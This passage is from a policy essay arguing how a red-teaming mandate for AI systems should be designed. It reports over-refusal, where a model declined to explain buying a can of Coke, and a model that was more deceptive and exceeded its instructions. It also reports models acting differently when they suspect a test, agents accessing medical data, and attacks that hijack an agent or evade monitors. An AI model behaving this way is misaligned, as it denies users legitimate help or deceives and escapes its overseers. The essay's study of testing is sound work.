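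Reviewers also have to check whether entries are accurate and safeguards are in place, not just whether the required information is there. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that DHS did not verify whether it had described its AI uses correctly. GAO later found that the department's January 2026 list contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards. Mobile Fortify's entry, for example, is complete but lists every safeguard as "in progress".

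No reviewer has time to examine every exemption closely, but an auditor can check a random sample. If 11 of the 110 federal exemptions are wrong and an auditor examines 20 chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 11 is 90%. Each exemption has only an 18% chance of being examined, though, so the consequences of a wrong one have to be serious. If compliance costs $25,000 and the auditor always recognises a wrong exemption, losing the exemption would have to cost the organisation about $140,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. A company could be fined that amount. Making an agency switch the system off until it passed its tests would probably work better than a fine, because one part of the government gains little by fining another.

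As well as a random sample of exemptions, the auditor should check some chosen deliberately, starting with recent downgrades, law-enforcement tools and pilots that have run for more than a few months. The random sample is still needed, because without it organisations would learn which exemptions nobody checks.

Classifications would need less auditing if the test were clearer. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision, but much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision-making process. For red-teaming, the test can be even more concrete, because an inspector can check in an afternoon whether a system combines text from strangers, private data and a way to send information out. This test would cover many more systems than "principal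 basis" does, including most office assistants, but most would need only the shared automated attacks. Companies would also have less reason to dispute their classification if the stricter class added a $500 test rather than a $25,000 one.

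## Does red-teaming find enough to justify making it compulsory?

Classifying systems correctly helps only if the tests find serious faults and somebody fixes them. Sceptics doubt that red-teaming does this reliably enough for a law to require it. They have good evidence that companies have sometimes done it badly, and a statistical argument that would apply even if every company did it well.

### "Security theater"

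The best-known criticism is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Mellon University study of 104 research papers and six real exercises, including those on OpenAI's GPT-4 and at the DEF CON conference. It found no agreement on what the exercises were for, who should carry them out or what companies should report. Two companies described six or seven months of red-teaming before release, while crowdworkers in other exercises spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some testers who were short of time kept returning to whichever harm was easiest to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of the faults. The paper concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", meaning a show of protection that makes nobody safer.

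All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led a company to withhold its model. A company can reasonably release a model after repairing it, so the releases alone don't prove the testing was for show. However, the companies published so little about their repairs that outsiders often couldn't tell whether the repairs had worked.

Feffer and colleagues also objected to what researchers chose to test. About two thirds of the papers dealt only with harms that people disagree about, such as violent images, and not with harms that almost everyone rejects, such as leaks of private data. Training a model to avoid disputed harms can make it refuse harmless requests, and in one example a model would not explain how to buy a can of Coke. A compulsory exercise with badly chosen targets could therefore make a product worse.

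The survey is now partly out of date, because it came before the ISO/IEC and ETSI standards and the EU's Code of Practice. But practice still varies widely. Some of the same researchers reviewed 228 exercises and methods for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, published in November 2026, and found time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some companies and researchers still don't describe the instructions they gave when they report red-teaming a system.

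### What a clean result can show

Suppose a company makes n independent attempts to produce a failure and none succeeds. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

After 1,000 clean attempts, the upper limit on the rate of bad conversations is 0.3%. For a chatbot that has a million conversations a day, that would allow as many as 3,000 bad ones a day. To bring the limit down to one a day, the company would need three million clean attempts. A computer could generate the attempts overnight, but a person judging one answer a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 working years. An AI judge would be faster, but if it overlooks a whole class of bad answers, extra attempts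 won't reveal them.

Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the attempts are independent and that future use will resemble them. Red-teamers often try many versions of a few ideas. If 1,000 prompts are rewordings of 20 ideas, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together, the company has in effect made only 20 attempts, and the limit is about 14%.

The second assumption is false when attackers adapt. They drop what fails and repeat what works, so a wording that random attempts would almost certainly miss can still do harm every day. A red team that adapts its attacks imitates these attackers much better than random attempts, but its attempts aren't a random sample, so the formula doesn't apply. If a skilled team finds nothing in two weeks, the company has learned that the system is hard to break in that time, but it can't convert that into a failure rate.

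A perfect score after fixes means little if the developer has only rerun the old attacks. Models increasingly treat prompts as possible tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

Red-teaming can prove that a system has a fault, but not that it has none, even if a thousand attacks fail. A law can therefore sensibly require companies to look for faults, but it shouldn't let them advertise a clean result as proof of safety.

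### Different testers find different faults

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* shows that the wording of the instructions can affect how many attacks succeed. The researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote them to cover three kinds of harm, each at three levels of detail. They gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that described the harm either very broadly or very precisely produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions that included examples also led to more successful attacks, while those that defined the harm led to fewer.

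The researchers deliberately varied the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets, so other differences between those sets may explain part of the result. Still, the experiment suggests that a company could get a better score by rewriting the instructions, without asking anyone to be lenient with its product.

A developer could get a better score by counting differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens the problem to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Suppose each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of working. Testers who try every attack once will report a success rate of about 2%. If they try each attack 50 times and count it as a success when any attempt works, they will report about 64%. A legal limit of 5% would therefore mean very little unless the law also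 specified how to count successes.

Results vary by chance even when the instructions, target and method of counting stay the same. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 automated break-in attempts against one deliberately vulnerable target. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs, so a company that ran it only once would have a 15% chance of a falsely reassuring result. Two independent runs would reduce that to about 2%. But this model never used a password it had found to get into another service, so even a hundred runs would probably miss attacks that depend on reusing passwords. The company would need a different attacker to find them.

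Using two red teams that don't communicate gives a rough estimate of how many faults both have missed, by much the same method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one team finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found a third of the first team's faults, so its 10 may be about a third of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Between them the teams have found 18, leaving about 12. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

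Test results can also go out of date even if the product hasn't changed, because someone may publish a new way to attack it. This is a good argument for retesting but a weak one against testing at all, since car inspections go out of date too and many places still require them.

### Who chooses and pays the testers

A company's own red team knows the product well, but Feffer and colleagues think it will probably never recommend cancelling the product because of its conflicting interests. They think outside teams may recommend cancellation but often lack the power to make it happen.

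Outside testers have conflicts of interest too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind two new laws on AI evaluators, says some of them tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." According to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026), one of these laws sets standards for independent verification organisations and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to advise, by November, on whether to define an adequate AI audit and whether to require evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

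A registry makes it easier to find out who red-teamed a system, but a developer can still influence the result by choosing whom to hire from it. *Red Teaming AI* (Fazelpour, Hadfield-Menell and Belli, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare chatbot. Engineers from a competitor, academics and advocates for underserved patients would each look for different problems. A developer worried about complaints from poorer patients could hire the engineers, who might do an honest and thorough job without noticing anything those patients would object to.

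A developer could also commission several tests and submit only the most favorable result. Suppose three teams each have an independent 60% chance of finding a dangerous fault. The chance that at least one misses it is 78%, so the developer would usually have a report that leaves the fault out. Drug companies could do the same with their trials, and many medical regulators require them to register a trial before it starts. The same rule would work for red-teaming, with developers registering every exercise in advance and reporting all of them.

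Letting the supervisor choose and pay the testers, as suggested above for the highest-risk systems, would remove most of these conflicts. Developers could reasonably worry about showing an unreleased product to outsiders, some of whom may work for rivals. They should be able to object to a particular tester if they give a reason, but not to choose the replacement. Testers also need legal protection, because they aren't independent if the developer can sue them for reporting a fault, whoever pays them. Sinha and colleagues recommend that companies grant this protection to people who test in good faith, and note that AI red teams often have no explicit way of holding either side to account.

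### What testing has changed

Feffer and colleagues criticise red-teaming, but they also provide some of the best evidence for it. In all six of their cases, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to get dangerous or unwanted answers from early versions. It then published some of the answers from before and after its fixes, with examples of requests that the early model fulfilled and the released one refused.

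Microsoft published its lessons from red-teaming more than 100 generative AI products in January 2025. Its testers found that simple tricks often work, so an attacker doesn't need advanced mathematics to break a system. In one product that processed video, they found an outdated component that could have given an attacker a way into internal resources. Microsoft also concluded that automated tools help testers cover more risks but can't replace human judgement, and that nobody ever finishes securing an AI system. The company chose which cases to describe and had an interest in making its red team look useful, so the paper is better evidence of the kinds of fault red-teaming finds than of how often it finds them.

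Government testers have also found faults that a developer missed. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The center combined two software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, and succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The product was already public, so an attacker could have found the flaws first.

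The clearest example of testing that stopped a release came in September 2026. OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) that the company confirmed the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, explains that the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more deceptive than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to finish a task.

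This is strong evidence that test results can now stop a release, which had not happened in any of the six earlier cases. It is weaker evidence for red-teaming, because a model can deceive its user or exceed its instructions when nobody is attacking it, so tests with difficult but honest tasks could have found both faults. OpenAI had also slowed an Astra release in August because of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026), but assessing that ability is a matter for capability evaluation.

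OpenAI planned to keep using the same underlying model for later versions, and in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which rarely cheated in Gray Swan's tests. The delay may have helped, but outsiders can't measure the improvement without a score for GPT-6.1 on the same tasks.

OpenAI did all this without a law on red-teaming, which a sceptic could cite as evidence against needing one. Jackson instead concludes that nobody should rely on a private company to make this decision. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic's models, and a company further behind its competitors might have released the model anyway. He is right about the incentives, and a duty to test matters most for a company that wouldn't have tested and stopped without one.

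### Do tested products cause fewer incidents?

Finding faults is useful only if it prevents harm, and prevented harm is much harder to measure than faults found. The six cases reviewed by Feffer and colleagues, Microsoft's lessons and the contests hosted by Gray Swan all record what attackers achieved. None of them includes data on whether the products caused fewer incidents after release than similar products that nobody had red-teamed.

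Comparing incident counts for red-teamed products and others would be misleading, because companies test their riskiest products most. Red-teamed products could have more incidents even if the testing helped, much as people in hospital are sicker than people at home.

A regulator could get better evidence by introducing the duty gradually and choosing at random which products to cover first. But serious incidents are rare, so the trial would have to be large. If 10% of untested products had a serious incident each year and red-teaming cut this to 5%, the regulator would need about 430 products in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There may not be that many companion chatbots. It would be cheaper to have an independent team attack products from both groups six months after release and compare the results. That would show whether the duty made products harder to break,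 but not whether fewer people got hurt.

Governments that require red-teaming now will be acting on weaker evidence than they would demand for a new drug. That is reasonable for a system that could kill someone or leak thousands of medical records, because attacks have repeatedly exposed such faults, and some were easy to fix. The requirement is harder to justify for a product whose worst failure is an embarrassing answer, particularly given the cost of a full exercise. In either case, the law should require companies to report enough data for someone to check later whether the requirement worked.

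### Could something else do the job?

Staged release provides far more data than any red team. If a product will eventually have a million conversations a day, giving it to 1% of users produces about 300,000 conversations in a month. If nobody sees a failure in any of them, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 100,000. Staged release works well for mistakes that users notice and can easily fix, but badly for leaks, which victims may never notice, and for attacks, because an attacker with a good trick has a strong reason to save it until the product has more users.

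**Monitoring** can catch attacks that the testers never thought of. Majumdar and colleagues argue that companies need it however well they test beforehand, because users and threats change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes testing as one of several layers of protection. OpenAI isolates models during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and adds protections against misuse at release. But attackers will try to evade monitors too, so a red team should test whether the monitor detects its attacks.

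Incident reporting would give regulators information that only companies have now. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues propose a system like those for medicines and transport. Companies would have to report a narrow set of severe incidents, and anyone could voluntarily report smaller ones. The compulsory part would be narrow because vague or very broad duties can leave regulators with too many poor reports. Such a system also costs less to set up than licensing or audits, which matters when the US AI Safety Institute had only $10 million to spend in 2024. But it only works after something has gone wrong, and companies don't always report incidents quickly. Jackson reports that OpenAI apparently took weeks to tell Australian officials that its agents had accessed government medical data.

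An advantage of liability is that it lets the company choose how to prevent harm. If better access controls would prevent more harm than a red team for the same money, the company can buy those instead. But victims may never find out what happened, and the company may be unable to pay. A start-up with $2 million can't lose more than $2 million, even if its product could do $50 million of damage.

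Independent evaluators with continuing access to a company could notice changes that a single red-teaming exercise would miss. Attacking the system would be part of their job, so this arrangement is more a way of doing red-teaming than an alternative to it.

Staged release, monitoring and incident reporting may together be enough for harm that a company can cheaply put right, and a regulator could reasonably leave red-teaming optional in those cases. For irreversible harm, these methods start too late, so red-teaming is worth requiring even though it misses some problems. The later safeguards then serve to limit the damage from whatever it missed.

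### What a mandate has to specify

Fazelpour and colleagues warn that red-teaming could become a "mere rubber stamp" for the industry's products. To avoid this, they want clear decisions about what testers should look for, who the testers are and what counts as success. A law that only told companies to "conduct red-teaming" would leave these choices to the developer.

Suppose a bank wants to release an assistant that answers customers' questions and can move money between accounts. The table shows how a rule could be written badly or well.

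| Element | A formality | A rule with some force |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Red-team the assistant before release | Attack the release version and a working copy of its payment tools for at least ten days, including attempts to pay a stranger and read another customer's records |
| Independence | The bank hires a suitable team | The supervisor assigns a team with no recent work for the bank or its supplier |
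| Pass criteria | The team finds no major problems | The bank has closed or contained every known way to pay a stranger or read another customer's records, and new attacks confirm it |
| Disclosure | The bank keeps the report | The supervisor sees everything, and the public sees the scope, effort, types of fault and repairs |

Pass criteria are the hardest part to get right. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier researchers who insisted that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one could make people share less about possible weaknesses. A bank that feared a bad grade might give the testers as little help as possible. EU financial supervisors avoid this problem by not giving grades, but a deployment rule needs criteria for whether the product can launch. The law could impose no penalty for the number of faults found, but a heavy one for launching with a severe fault that the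 company knew about and had neither fixed nor contained. A bank that found 40 faults and repaired them would then be in a better position than one that found three and ignored them.

This approach could still reward lazy testers, since a team that finds nothing leaves the bank with nothing to fix. To check for this, the supervisor can have someone plant ten known faults in the test copy, which costs little. If the team finds seven of them but no real faults, that is some evidence that few real ones exist. If it finds only one, another team should repeat the exercise. Planted faults are probably easier to find than real ones, so this check sets only a minimum standard.

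Companies have a legitimate reason to keep some results secret, because a working attack is useful to criminals until someone fixes the fault. But they can safely publish how long the testers worked, what access they had, what the exercise cost and which risks they left out. They should normally publish the instructions too, since results are hard to interpret without them. If publishing part of them would help an attacker, the supervisor should still see the full text.

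The rule must also ensure that somebody acts on the report. Majumdar and colleagues call red-teaming "performative" when a company doesn't track the problems, fix them and check that the fixes haven't caused new ones. For each severe fault, the bank should name the person responsible for fixing it and record what they changed. Testers who did not design the fix should then try to get past it with new attacks before any customer uses the assistant.
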